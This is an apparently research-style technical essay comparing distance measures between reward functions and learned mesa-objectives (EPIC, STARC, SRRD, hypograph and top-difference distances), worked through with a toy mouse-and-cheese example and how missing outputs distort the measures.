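The order is right, but the first distance should be 0, because shaping changes no preferences. Skalse and colleagues suggest that noise makes the estimates too large. This can't fully explain the errors, because the last estimate is below 2, the true distance from a reward to its negative. Noise in the estimates of V would weaken correlations of either sign and pull every distance towards √2 (about 1.41), the value for unrelated rewards, which would account for both errors. Someone who measured 0.90 for an unknown objective therefore could not tell whether it was equivalent to the true one.

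The later paper *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) tested a newer distance, SRRD, against EPIC, DARD and direct comparison of the rewards without first converting them to a standard form. When the rewards differed only by shaping, SRRD did best, followed by DARD and then EPIC. The gaps shrank as the researchers added random noise to the rewards, and with enough noise all four methods performed about equally. These results suggest that removing shaping helps only if shaping accounts for much of the difference between the rewards.

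Rewards also differ in how easy they are to learn from, and distances that ignore shaping deliberately leave out part of this difference. As *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) points out, a reward that a robot gets only for completing its task may match what the designer wants but come too rarely for the robot to learn efficiently. The distances compare what two objectives favour, so they predict behaviour only if the system is good at pursuing its objective.

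### When means become ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a seemingly slight error in a reward function that leads to the worst possible behaviour. The example has three states. In the common state, the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability ε at each step. It then reaches an intermediate state, where the reward is −1 per step. From there it can stay or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns the agent to the common state.

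Take M = 20 and ε = 0.01. An agent that always moves on earns an average true reward of about 0.19 per step. Suppose the learned reward for the intermediate state is 1 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, always moving on earns about 0.21 per step, because the agent spends most of its time waiting in the common state. Staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step, so the agent stays there. Its average true reward is then −1, the lowest any policy can get.

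This error is easy to make because the intermediate state is unpleasant in itself but valuable as a step toward the goal. If we score each state with 90% of its true reward and 10% of its value (how good the future looks from there), we get almost exactly the learned reward above, apart from a constant shared by all states. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of mixing, however small, produces the same disaster if M is large enough and ε small enough.

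They also show how such mixing can arise. Suppose people judge short clips partly by how promising the final state looks, but the learning method assumes they judge only by the rewards within each clip. If each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, the method can learn each state's value as if it were reward. Marklund and colleagues think this explains a failure that Ibarz and colleagues observed in Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent stayed at the top rung, because the learned reward function rewarded it just for being there.

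This is consistent with the STARC bound, which guarantees a small loss when the distance is small, because a small error in the scores does not guarantee a small distance. The table uses a discount factor of 0.99, which gives the same best policies as Marklund and colleagues' version. EPIC weights all states and actions equally, and STARC uses the L2 formula above with a random policy for V.

| Score for the intermediate state | EPIC distance | STARC distance | What the agent does there |
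|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (true reward) | 0 | 0 | Moves on to the goal |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.13 | Moves on to the goal |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.99 | Stays |

The last error is almost as large as an error can be under STARC. The reward of 20 dominates the raw scores and is the same in the true and learned rewards, but STARC depends on what the agent can choose. If the agent acts at random afterwards, moving on from the intermediate state is worth about 2.5 more than staying under the true reward, but about 1.4 less under the learned reward. The preference at the most important decision is therefore reversed, so the result doesn't conflict with the bound.

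EPIC's bound also holds, but it is useless here because it allows a loss of more than 14,000, while the best and worst policies differ by only 68 when the agent starts in the common state. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves a related limit on learning rewards from data. For any learning method, some true reward forces a regret of order √(Cε), where ε here is the unavoidable error in approximating the reward and C accounts for how poorly the data cover what a policy might do. Even a small average error can therefore lead to large regret when coverage is weak.

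Potential shaping can reward progress safely because it rewards only changes in potential. An agent that enters a promising state receives its potential once, and staying there reduces the agent's reward by (1 − γ)Φ per step if Φ is positive. Under the mistaken reward, the agent is rewarded again for every step it stays. If a mesa-objective has come to include the value of useful intermediate states, we need to know whether it rewards reaching them or being in them.

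### Using these distances on a learned system

The theorems about STARC assume finite sets of states and actions. Their proofs rely on the fact that all ways of measuring the size of a finite list agree up to constant factors, which is not true of infinite lists. We can still estimate a STARC distance for a robot arm, as in Reacher, but the guarantee no longer applies. Even in the finite case, the theorems prove only that the constants U and L exist. To turn a measured distance into a limit on losses, someone has to calculate U for the specific environment.

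We also need to know how actions lead to states. Skalse and colleagues don't see this as a serious limitation, since their formula requires only samples of what happens next, which anyone training a system by trial and error can collect in the training environment. But to assess what a system will do after deployment, we need samples from conditions that may not exist yet.

The most demanding assumption is that the mesa-objective is a reward function over the same states and actions as the base reward. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends these distances for data sets that contain the true rewards. Even if we could recover a mesa-objective, it might not have this form. The mouse's original g subtracted half a point for each lap of the room. A step-by-step reward can penalize a lap only if the state records how far around the room the mouse has gone,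 which its position alone doesn't show. We can add this record to the state, since the base reward doesn't have to depend on it. But we have to know that the system's objective depends on laps before we know what to add.

Both objectives must also use the same discount factor. The shaped reward in the first table is equivalent to the original only when γ is 0.9. Suppose a mouse has learned exactly those shaped rewards but plans with a γ of 0.5. From the corner, its return is −8 for going to the middle and staying there, and −2 for never leaving. It therefore stays in the corner and gets no cheese, even though EPIC and STARC, calculated with a γ of 0.9, both give a distance of zero between its reward function and the base reward.

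## What goes wrong when an output has no preimage?

None of the mouse's plans leads to the tunnel (T), so the induced mesa-utility assigns it no score. The commenter on *An observation about Hubinger et al.’s framework for learned optimization* would assign it a very low number or −∞. We could also keep excluding such outputs, as in the single-task comparisons. Either approach can produce badly misleading distances, and how much that matters depends partly on why the preimage is empty.

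### Why a preimage can be empty

Sometimes the system cannot produce the output at all. In many language models, the last layer takes a list of numbers x from the rest of the network and gives each token (a word or part of a word) the score w·x, where w is that token's list of weights. Suppose one token's weights are an average of three other tokens' weights. Its score is then the same average of their scores, so it can never beat all three, and a model that always emits the top-scoring token will never emit it. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, checked 150 public language and translation models and found such tokens in 13, all of them translation models. The tokens were mostly rare and noisy, so being unable to emit them probably did little harm. But if we count a whole set of next-token probabilities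 as one output, the same layer rules out far more outputs, because the roughly 1,000 numbers in x can't set 30,000 probabilities independently.

Some search engines have larger gaps. They represent queries and documents as vectors, and their output is the set of documents whose vectors best match the query's. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove that if the vectors have too few dimensions, there are some sets that no query can return by a clear margin. The vectors need at least 425 dimensions for queries to be able to return every possible set of 100 documents from a million, with a score gap of 0.2 between the chosen documents and the rest. The practical requirement is probably much higher. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly so that queries could return every pair of documents, the trend suggested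 that 512 dimensions would stop being enough at about 500,000 documents.

A system may also be able to produce an output but never consider it. The mouse could physically enter the tunnel, but its planner never generates a plan to go there. Economists study the same problem in shoppers. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) describes someone who picks the best item on the first page of search results without looking at the second page, even if it has a better one.

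Other outputs are missing only on some tasks. The video game Dota 2 has 1,837,080 possible actions (Huang and Ontañón, 2020, *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*), but a player without enough gold can't buy an item. If the rules make an output impossible for everyone, we can remove it from the output space for that task. Another commenter on the observation post allows for this by letting the set of actions depend on the situation. The case is different if the mouse's plan "turn left and keep going" reaches the tunnel from one starting point but not from another, because the tunnel exists in both tasks and the base objective still scores it.

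Finally, a suitable candidate may exist that the investigator has not found. Only this case is a failure of measurement. It is hard to rule out, because one plan that ends in the tunnel is enough to show that the preimage isn't empty, but even a long search without success is very little evidence that it is. Grivas and colleagues therefore began with a quick search for an x that would make a given token win. When that failed, they used a slower method that either found such an x or proved that none existed. The proof works because the last layer follows a simple linear rule, which we can't assume of a learned planner. It also covers only the last layer, so a token might win for some x that the rest of the network never produces.

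Behaviour can sometimes show that a system considered an option. Masatlioglu and colleagues assume that removing an ignored option doesn't change which other options a person considers. Under this assumption, if removing an option the person didn't choose changes their choice, they must have considered that option and preferred their original choice to it. So if blocking the tunnel made a mouse switch from the corner to the middle, we could conclude that it had considered the tunnel. But if it still went to the corner, we couldn't tell whether it had. A mouse that picks the best plan from a fixed list would still go to the corner after the tunnel was blocked, whether or not the tunnel had been on its list.

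### Minus infinity

A score of −∞ is enough to predict the mouse's choice, but a distance also depends on how far apart the scores are. The tunnel's base utility is finite, so the difference at T is infinite. This makes the mean absolute difference, the L2 distance and the largest single difference infinite too.

This happens in both tasks and for every mouse without a tunnel plan. A mouse that always finds the cheese and a mouse that always runs away from it are both infinitely far from the base objective, so we can't rank them. We also can't compare the two mice with each other, because that requires subtracting −∞ from −∞, which is undefined. For the same reason, we can't show that a mouse's objective is at distance zero from itself.

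Normalizing the scores doesn't help. The mean of (1, 0, 0, −∞) is −∞, and subtracting it from the tunnel's score of −∞ is again undefined, so the Pearson distance doesn't exist. Distances that use only the order of the scores avoid the problem, because the tunnel still ranks last.

### A large finite penalty

Programmers often use a very negative number to rule out an action. Huang and Ontañón describe masking, which replaces a network's score for each invalid action with a number such as −100 million before converting the scores to probabilities. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) applies the same method to assigning jobs to machines. In masking, the exact number hardly matters because the conversion raises e to the power of each score, so −1,000 and −100 million both give a probability of practically zero.

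In a distance, the exact number does matter. Give the tunnel a score of −K and weight all four outputs equally.

| | C | M | D | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base utility u*, Task 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Base utility u*, Task 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Induced mesa-utility u_m, both tasks | 1 | 0 | 0 | −K |

The mean absolute difference is K/4 in Task 1 and (1 + 1 + 0 + K + 0.5)/4 in Task 2. At K = 100, the distances are 25 and 25.6. They differ by less than 3%, even though the mouse gets all the cheese in Task 1 and none in Task 2. The mouse's mistaken preference for the corner over the middle adds only 0.5 to the Task 2 distance, while the tunnel adds about 25.

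Distances between rankings have a similar weakness. In *Comparing Top k Lists* (2003), Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar compare the top results of different search engines, which often include pages that only one engine lists. One of their distances puts every missing page at a fixed position ℓ and adds up the differences in position. If ℓ is large, the total mostly depends on how many pages the lists don't share. *An information measure for comparing top k lists* (2013) criticizes another penalty-based distance for the same reason. Rankings at least have a natural choice for ℓ, the first position after the end of the list.

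K has no natural value because g has no fixed units. If we multiply all of g's scores by 1,000, a tunnel score of −100 is equivalent to −0.1 on the original scale, so the same penalty can be large or trivial for the same mouse.

The Pearson distance puts the scores on a common scale, but it still depends on K. To calculate the correlation ρ, we take the average product of the two lists and subtract the product of their averages. This gives (3 + K)/16 in Task 1 and −(3 + K)/32 in Task 2. The variance of u_m is (3 + 2K + 3K²)/16, and the variance of u* is 3/16 in Task 1 and 11/64 in Task 2. Dividing by the square root of the product of the variances gives

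Task 1: ρ = (3 + K) / √(3(3 + 2K + 3K²))

Task 2: ρ = −(3 + K) / √(11(3 + 2K + 3K²))

The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), as before.

| K | Pearson distance, Task 1 | Pearson distance, Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.872 |
| 1 | 0.303 | 0.845 |
| 10 | 0.540 | 0.780 |
| 100 | 0.574 | 0.768 |
| Limit as K grows | 0.577 | 0.766 |

The mouse goes to the corner in every row, but raising K makes its success in Task 1 look worse and its failure in Task 2 look better.

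This happens because a large K makes the difference between scores of 1 and 0 negligible. After normalization, u_m approaches (0.577, 0.577, 0.577, −1.732), where every output that has a plan gets the same score and the output without one gets a lower score. In the limit, u_m depends only on which outputs the mouse can represent. A mouse that prefers the middle gets all the cheese in Task 2, but if it also lacks a tunnel plan, its distance at K = 100 is 0.763, almost the same as the corner-seeker's 0.768.

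Setting K to 0 isn't neutral either, because it assumes that the mouse likes the tunnel exactly as much as the door. If the plan exists but the investigator hasn't found it, it is better to report a range of distances. The mouse's chosen plan scores 1, so a tunnel plan that it also considered can't score more than 1. Trying every tunnel score up to 1 gives distances from 0 to 0.577 in Task 1 and from 0.766 to 0.872 in Task 2. These ranges don't overlap, so the disagreement is larger in Task 2 whatever the missing score is.

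### Leaving the output out

Leaving out the tunnel gave sensible Pearson distances for one mouse, but the method becomes unreliable when we compare mice with different plans.

Suppose another mouse has only one plan, to go to the door. Once we remove the other three outputs, each objective has only one score, so it is constant. By Skalse and colleagues' convention for constant objectives, the distance is 0. This mouse never gets any cheese, but it appears perfectly aligned. A more capable mouse has plans for all four places and scores them (0, 1, 0, 0) in Task 2. It gets all the cheese, but its distance is 0.25 because it undervalues the tunnel. We could compare the mice on only the outputs they share, but here they share only the door.

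Omission can also break the triangle inequality. Consider two more mice in Task 2.

| | C | M | D | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base utility u* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mouse with no plan for the middle | 0 | no plan | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mouse that avoids the middle | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The mouse with no plan for the middle agrees with the base objective on the three outputs it can represent, so the Pearson distance between them is 0. Its distance from the mouse that avoids the middle is also 0. But the distance between the base objective and the mouse that avoids the middle is 0.90, because they differ strongly on the one output the other two comparisons left out. If we used the mouse with no plan for the middle as a stand-in for the base objective, we would wrongly conclude that the mouse that avoids the middle was aligned.

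The triangle inequality can fail because the set of outputs changes from one comparison to the next. Fagin and colleagues show that this can happen even if each comparison includes every item on either list. They apply a version of the Kendall distance, which counts pairs in opposite orders, to three lists of top-two results: (1, 2), (1, 3) and (3, 4). The first two lists are 1 apart and the last two are 2 apart, so the route from (1, 2) to (3, 4) through (1, 3) has length 3, but the direct distance is at least 4. A related distance avoids this by comparing all lists over one fixed set of items.

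Statisticians encounter the same problem when they calculate correlations from incomplete data. SAS's *Missing values and pairwise correlations* (2012) gives an example with three variables and six observations, two of which are incomplete. If we use whichever observations are complete for each pair of variables, the correlations are 0.49, 0.42 and −0.72. No three complete lists could have these correlations. The first two correspond to angles of about 61 and 65 degrees between lists, so the third angle can't be more than about 126 degrees, but a correlation of −0.72 corresponds to about 136.

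The most serious danger is leaving out the output that matters most. Suppose a new task has a crumb of cheese worth 1 in the corner and a whole wheel worth 10 in the tunnel, so the base utilities are (1, 0, 0, 10). If we leave out the tunnel, they become (1, 0, 0), identical to the corner-seeking mouse's scores. The distance is then 0, even though the mouse gets only a tenth of the utility it could have got.

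### Objective or capability?

Whether the tunnel belongs in the comparison depends on whether we blame its absence on the mouse's objective or on its capability.

One argument for blaming the objective is that a mouse with no plan for the tunnel behaves exactly like one that hates the tunnel, and training scores only behaviour. Preferences can also determine what a system considers. Masatlioglu and colleagues point out that people may choose what to look at by weighing the effort of looking against the expected benefit. Similarly, a planner might learn to skip plans that resemble ones that scored badly under g. The tunnel's preimage would then be empty because of what g rewards. On this view, the tunnel should count against the mouse, and a system with too few plans can't be robustly aligned. The distance would also change whenever the mouse gained a plan, even if g stayed the same.

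The argument for attributing the failure to capability starts from g, which would give a direct route into the tunnel a score of 0, the same as the door, so the mouse has no preference against the tunnel. Suppose neither this mouse nor one that loves cheese has a plan for using the tunnel. Both miss the wheel of cheese, but if we gave them the plan, only the cheese-lover would use it. A penalty for the missing plan hides this difference, which is the one we most need to know about if the system might later become more capable.

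Mistaking an overlooked option for a rejected one can even reverse our conclusions about an objective. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, simulated a robot that infers a person's preferences from the routes they choose across a grid containing lava. The robot was sometimes wrong about which routes the person had considered. In the worst case, the person chose the better of two bad routes, while the robot assumed they had rejected several shorter routes with less lava. It concluded that the person wanted long routes and more lava, when they wanted to avoid both. Giving the tunnel a score of −K makes the same mistake if the mouse never considered the tunnel.

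However, we can't always work out how g would score a plan the system has never generated. The mouse's g is a simple rule we wrote down, but a learned g might give arbitrary scores to unfamiliar plans. Masking illustrates the risk. When a mask rules out an action, training doesn't adjust the network's score for that action that time. Huang and Ontañón trained agents with a mask to gather resources in a simple strategy game, then removed the mask. The agents' average game score fell from 40 to 34 on the smallest map and to 17 on the largest, as they tried to command units that weren't valid choices. The network was scoring actions rather than representing an agent's objective, but a learned g could be just as unreliable on plans it didn't score in training.

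Behaviour alone can't settle the question. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes an agent as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. It proves that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner. Preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve this. If we reverse the reward function and make the planner seek the opposite of what it is given, the behaviour stays the same and the explanation is about equally simple. *Limited attention and models of choice* (Carpentiere and Petralia, 2025) shows that we can recast many models of choice as special cases of limited attention, so the same choices can have very different explanations. Examining the planner helps, because investigators can then check whether it ever generates a tunnel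 plan.

For a distance between objectives, blaming capability seems the better default, as long as we also report what the missing plans cost. Regret divides neatly into two losses:

loss from missing plans = max u* over all outputs − max u* over outputs with a plan

loss from the choice = max u* over outputs with a plan − u*(m(x))

The mouse loses 9 in the task with the wheel of cheese, all from missing plans, and 1 in Task 2, all from its choice. But if the planner skips the tunnel because of what g rewards, some of the 9 is due to the objective, and we would have to study how the planner generates its plans to find out how much.

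## Which distances still work when some scores are missing?

Most distances compare the two objectives one output at a time, which is a problem for the tunnel (T) because the mouse's objective has no score for it. Three existing methods avoid this problem. One matches each output to its neighbours, another uses only the preferences that exist, and the third estimates averages from whatever steps a data set contains. The methods were designed for optimization problems, people's choices and reward functions. Applying them to mesa-objectives is only a proposal, and none of the works below tests it.

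### Matching an output to its neighbours

Picture an objective as a chart with one bar per output. The top of each bar is at the output's score, and the bar extends downwards forever. The region that the bars fill is the objective's hypograph:

hypo u = { (o, α) : α ≤ u(o) }

An output scored −∞ contributes no points to the hypograph. We can still compare two hypographs by measuring how far each point in one is from the nearest point in the other, because the nearest point can belong to a different output. For example, a point above the tunnel can be close to a point above the corner.

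This requires a distance between outputs. Suppose the tunnel's entrance is 0.3 metres from the corner (C), and every other pair of places is at least 1 metre apart. The distance between two points is the larger of the distance between their outputs and the difference between their heights. The Hausdorff distance between two hypographs is the greatest distance from any point in either one to the nearest point in the other.

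Royset's *Set-Convergence and Its Application* (2020) gives a condition that makes this distance easier to calculate. Royset states it for minimization, so we flip the signs. When there are finitely many outputs, the distance is the smallest η such that, whenever either objective gives an output a score s, the other objective gives a score of at least s − η to some output within η of it.

In Task 1, the base utilities are (1, 0, 0, 0) for the corner, the middle, the door and the tunnel, and the mouse's scores are (1, 0, 0, −∞). Each of the first three outputs matches itself because its score equals its base utility. The tunnel has a base utility of 0, and the nearest output with a high enough score under g is the corner, 0.3 metres away. The distance is therefore 0.3.

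In Task 2, the base utilities are (0, 1, 0, 0.5). The middle has a base utility of 1, but g gives it 0, and every other place is at least 1 metre away. The distance is therefore 1. The missing plan still affects the distance in Task 1, but less than the mouse's real mistake does in Task 2.

With this distance, we also don't need to choose an exact penalty. If we replace −∞ with −K, the results are still 0.3 and 1 for any K of at least 0.3, because the corner is still the tunnel's best match.

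Optimization theorists developed these tools for a similar problem. In one of Royset's examples, the task is to minimize (x + 1)² subject to the rule that x must be 0. The exact version of the problem adds an infinite penalty for breaking the rule, and the approximate version adds a finite penalty, θx². The two versions differ by infinity at every x except 0, however large θ is, but their solutions are close when θ is large. With θ = 99, the approximate version has its minimum at x = −0.01 with a value of 0.99, and the exact version has its minimum at x = 0 with a value of 1. As θ grows, the region on or above the approximate curve converges to the region on or above the exact one. These regions are the equivalent of hypographs for minimization.

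Conversely, two problems can have hypographs that are far apart even though their formulas are almost equal everywhere. Suppose we want the largest x for which x³ − x² − x + 1 is at most 0. This condition allows x = 1 and everything up to −1, so the answer is 1. If we add a tiny positive number to the formula, x = 1 is no longer allowed and the answer drops to just below −1. A learned planner could behave similarly if a small change in its rule for discarding plans removed its best one.

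### What closeness guarantees

Royset (2019), in *Stability and Error Analysis for Optimization and Generalized Equations*, proves two results that we can restate for maximization. If the distance between the hypographs is η, then:

- The highest scores under the two objectives differ by at most η.
- Any output that g scores within ε of its best is within η of some output whose base utility is within about ε + 2η of the best.

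The second result follows from the definition. The point at the top of the bar for the mouse's choice has a neighbour in the other hypograph that is at most η away and at most η lower. The two best scores also differ by at most η, so the neighbour's base utility is at most 2η below the best.

This guarantees a good output near the system's choice, but the choice itself can be bad. Suppose the only cheese is in the tunnel, so the base utilities are (0, 0, 0, 1). The corner under g matches the tunnel under u*, so the distance is 0.3, the same as in Task 1, even though the mouse gets all the cheese in Task 1 and none here.

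To limit regret, we also need to assume that nearby outputs have similar base utilities. If base utility changes by at most κ per metre, then

regret ≤ (2 + κ) η

In the example, κ is 1/0.3, or about 3.3, because the tunnel and the corner are 0.3 metres apart and their scores differ by 1. The bound is then 1.6, which is no use because the mouse can lose at most 1. The bound is more useful for something like a steering angle, where a slight change usually makes little difference. It would be a poor choice for computer code, where changing one character can break a program, unless the distance between programs reflected what they do.

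### Unlimited output spaces

With infinitely many outputs, the Hausdorff distance can be infinite even if every score is finite. For example, if the outputs are all the real numbers and the two objectives are x and 2x, their hypographs grow apart without limit. Royset therefore uses a truncated version, which measures only from points within a radius ρ of a chosen centre, though their nearest matches may lie outside that radius.

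The truncated distance satisfies the triangle inequality only if the radius for the two shorter comparisons is more than twice the radius for the direct one. It also misses differences outside the radius. In the earlier task with a crumb in the corner and a wheel of cheese in the tunnel, the base utilities are (1, 0, 0, 10). The full distance is 9, because the best match for the tunnel's 10 is the corner's 1. With a radius of 5 around the corner at height 0, the distance falls to 4. Royset's theorem requires a radius large enough to include the best scores, so it doesn't apply to the distance of 4.

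The Attouch-Wets distance avoids choosing one radius by averaging over all of them. Royset (2019), in *Approximations of Semicontinuous Functions with Applications to Stochastic Optimization and Statistical Estimation*, defines it as

d(u, v) = ∫₀^∞ d_ρ(u, v) e^(−ρ) dρ

For each point within ρ of the centre, we find its distance to each of the two hypographs and take the difference. The largest difference is d_ρ. The factor e^(−ρ) gives less weight to larger radii, which keeps the total finite. The result is a metric on objectives that may assign −∞ to some outputs, as long as their hypographs are closed and not empty. An objective that assigns −∞ to every output, like that of a mouse with no plans, has an empty hypograph and would have to be treated separately.

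But the factor that keeps the total finite also gives less weight to high stakes. Suppose the middle is 1 metre from the corner, and the centre is again the corner at height 0. The Attouch-Wets distance is then 0.22 in Task 1, 0.52 in Task 2 and 0.49 in the task with the wheel. The mouse loses nine times as much in the wheel task as in Task 2, yet the distance is slightly smaller. When the list of outputs is finite, the ordinary Hausdorff distance seems the better choice, because it is finite whenever both objectives score at least one output, and it doesn't give less weight to high stakes.

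### The price of a metre

Both hypograph distances treat a gap of 0.3 metres between outputs as equal to a gap of 0.3 in utility. If we measure the room in centimetres, the tunnel is 30 units from the corner and the Hausdorff distance is 30 in both tasks, so the missing plan hides the mouse's mistake, as a large penalty did. If we use kilometres, with the middle still a metre from the corner, the distances are 0.0003 and 0.001, and the mouse appears almost perfectly aligned in both tasks. Anyone using these distances has to choose a conversion rate between utility and the distance between outputs, and use it for every system.

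The units of g cause a similar problem. Multiplying g by 1,000 raises the distance in Task 1 from 0.3 to 999 without changing what the mouse does. We could rescale g on each task to run from 0 to 1 over the outputs that have plans, as the mouse's scores already do. But the scale then depends on which plans exist. If the mouse discovered a plan for the tunnel and scored it −9, the rescaled scores would be (1, 0.9, 0.9, 0), and the distance in Task 1 would rise to 0.9, even though the mouse's behaviour and its preferences among the other places would not change.

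Rescaling the base utilities as well would be worse. In the wheel task they would become (0.1, 0, 0, 1), and the distance would fall from 9 to 0.3. We should leave them in their original units because the size of a loss matters.

### Using only the preferences that exist

Another approach, the top-difference semimetric of Nishimura and Ok, ignores scores and compares best choices across menus. It also covers incomplete preferences, in which some pairs of options are unranked. In that case, an option counts as a best choice if nothing else on the menu beats it.

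If we rank the tunnel last, the mouse's preferences are complete. If we leave it unranked, the mouse prefers no other option to it, so it is among the best choices on every menu that includes it.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tunnel ranked last | 3 | 17 |
| Tunnel unranked | 4 | 18 |

The largest possible distance between two complete preferences over four options is 26. Under either treatment, the mouse is close to the base objective in Task 1 and far from it in Task 2, and neither treatment requires choosing a penalty.

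Nishimura and Ok's formula for calculating the distance without listing every menu also shows how much the tunnel contributes. For n outputs,

D = Σ_o [ 2^(n−1−a) + 2^(n−1−b) − 2 · 2^c ]

Here a is the number of outputs that beat o under the base objective, b is the number that beat it under the mesa-objective, and c is the number of other outputs that beat it under neither. The first two terms count the menus on which o is a best choice under each objective, and the last subtracts twice the number of menus on which it is a best choice under both. In Task 1, only the corner beats the tunnel under the base objective, so the tunnel is a best choice on four menus, including the menu that contains only the tunnel. If g ranks the tunnel last, it is a best choice only on that menu, so it contributes 4 + 1 − 2 = 3.

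The tunnel also contributes 3 in Task 2 if we rank it last, and 4 in either task if we leave it unranked. The other three outputs contribute nothing in Task 1 and 14 in Task 2. So the mouse's mistake accounts for most of the distance in Task 2.

Whether to rank an option last or leave it unranked depends on why its score is missing. If the mouse has no plan for the tunnel, it never goes there, so ranking the tunnel last describes its choices correctly. If the mouse may have a plan that nobody has found, leaving the tunnel unranked is better because the mouse might choose it.

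Leaving an unscored option unranked can also produce accidental agreement. Nishimura and Ok point out that their semimetric can't distinguish being indifferent among all the options from being unable to compare any of them, since every option is a best choice in both cases. In Task 1, the base objective is indifferent between the middle and the tunnel. A mouse that can't compare them matches the base objective exactly on that menu, even though the mouse has no preference that agrees with the base objective's.

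The same problem is more serious in the wheel task. If we rank the tunnel last, the distance is 15. If we leave it unranked, the distance is only 8, because the tunnel then counts as a best choice for the mouse wherever it is a best choice for the base objective. Leaving it unranked gives the mouse partial credit for an output it can't produce.

The top-difference ignores the size of a loss, so the distance would still be 15 if the tunnel held 1.01 pieces of cheese instead of 10. This distance is also less than the distance of 17 for Task 2, where the mouse loses only one piece.

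When evidence about g is incomplete, the semimetric at least lets us use what we have. Suppose we know that the mouse prefers the corner to the middle and the middle to the door, but have no evidence comparing the corner with the door. We could add the implied preference for the corner over the door. Nishimura and Ok prove that, if there are no ties, adding all such implied preferences and no others gives the smallest top-difference from the known preferences of any transitive set that includes them. This fills some gaps, but it can't rank the tunnel, because we know no preferences involving it.

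### When the gap is in the data

Sometimes the objective does have a score, but the data don't include it. This often happens with rewards for single steps. A 10 × 10 grid has 10,000 pairs of start and end squares, even with a single action, but data from a robot that can move only to neighbouring squares cover fewer than 400 of them.

EPIC handles missing scores badly. When researchers estimate its averages over random steps from a sample, the standard formula divides the sum of the available rewards by the full number of steps, including the missing ones. Each missing step therefore counts as a reward of 0.

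*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* demonstrates the effect of missing steps using eight states and randomly shaped rewards. All the shaped rewards are equivalent, so EPIC's standard form should give the same value for a given step every time. It did when the data was complete, but the values had a standard deviation of 2.84 when about a third of the steps were missing and 7.36 when about 77% were missing, compared with an unshaped reward of only 1 for every step.

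The paper's alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), replaces EPIC's random steps with steps that follow the structure of the data. For a step from s to s′, its standard form is

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅) ]

S₁ contains the states that follow s′, and S₂ contains those that follow s, except states that end the episode. S₃ contains all the start states in the data, and S₄ contains all the end states. S₅ contains the states that follow S₁, and S₆ contains those that follow S₂.

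The first three averages serve the same purpose as EPIC's. But they use different sets of states, so the potentials of S₁, S₂, S₃ and S₄ no longer cancel. The last four averages remove these potentials. They also introduce the potentials of S₅ and S₆, but each appears twice with opposite signs, so they cancel.

The last two averages can still require steps that are missing from the data, such as a jump from an arbitrary start state to a state in S₆. However, S₂ is part of S₃ and S₁ is part of S₄, so the data should contain at least some of the required steps.

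We can test this on the mouse that moves between the corner and the middle (M). It has an original reward and a shaped one that favour the same behaviour, so the distance between them should be 0. Suppose the data contain every step except the one from the middle to the corner. The standard forms are then:

| Step | EPIC, original | EPIC, shaped | SRRD, original | SRRD, shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
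| C to C | −0.5 | 1.525 | −0.5 | 1.525 |
| C to M | 0.5 | −1.525 | 0.95 | 2.975 |
| M to M | 0.5 | 2.975 | 0.45 | 2.475 |

Under SRRD, the shaped values are each 2.025 higher than the original ones. The Pearson distance ignores added constants, so it is 0, as it should be. Under EPIC, one missing step raises the distance from 0 to 0.77. If EPIC averages only over the steps in the data, instead of counting the missing one as 0, the distance is 0.86.

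The paper also proves a theorem that limits the leftover shaping relative to the largest value that the standard form could have. The limit is M/Z for EPIC, 2M/3Z for DARD and M/3Z for SRRD, where M is now the largest potential and Z the largest reward without shaping. This is weaker support for SRRD than it appears, because in the worst case the proof limits the leftover shaping itself to 2M for all three methods. SRRD's limit is lower only because its formula has more terms, which raises the largest possible value that the proof divides by. The paper acknowledges that the theorem may not predict which method performs best in practice.

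In experiments on 20 × 20 grids, researchers compared samples of rewards that differed only by shaping. EPIC and DARD did worse than SRRD at first but improved as the data covered more of the possible steps. When the agent could move only to adjacent squares, the data never covered more than 10% of the possible steps. SRRD still did best, while EPIC did little better than comparing the rewards directly without removing shaping.

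A second experiment tested whether the distances could identify which agent a reward function came from. The researchers used seven settings, from simple grids to StarCraft II and hospital records. They took rewards from four sources, three of which inferred the rewards from behaviour. They assigned each new reward function to the agent whose known reward functions were closest to it. The table gives the percentage of reward functions that each distance classified correctly.

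| | Direct | EPIC | DARD | SRRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 28 combinations | 67.3 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 73.6 |
| SRRD's largest gain over EPIC (simulated drone combat) | 52.5 | 63.7 | 65.1 | 78.3 |
| SRRD's largest shortfall against DARD (StarCraft II) | 75.1 | 75.3 | 78.1 | 77.0 |

SRRD was significantly more accurate than the direct comparison in all 28 combinations, than EPIC in 22, and than DARD in 24. The researchers didn't know the discount factor behind the rewards, so they chose the value that worked best on the training examples. They didn't test STARC because it requires estimates of long-run value, which they consider too computationally demanding.

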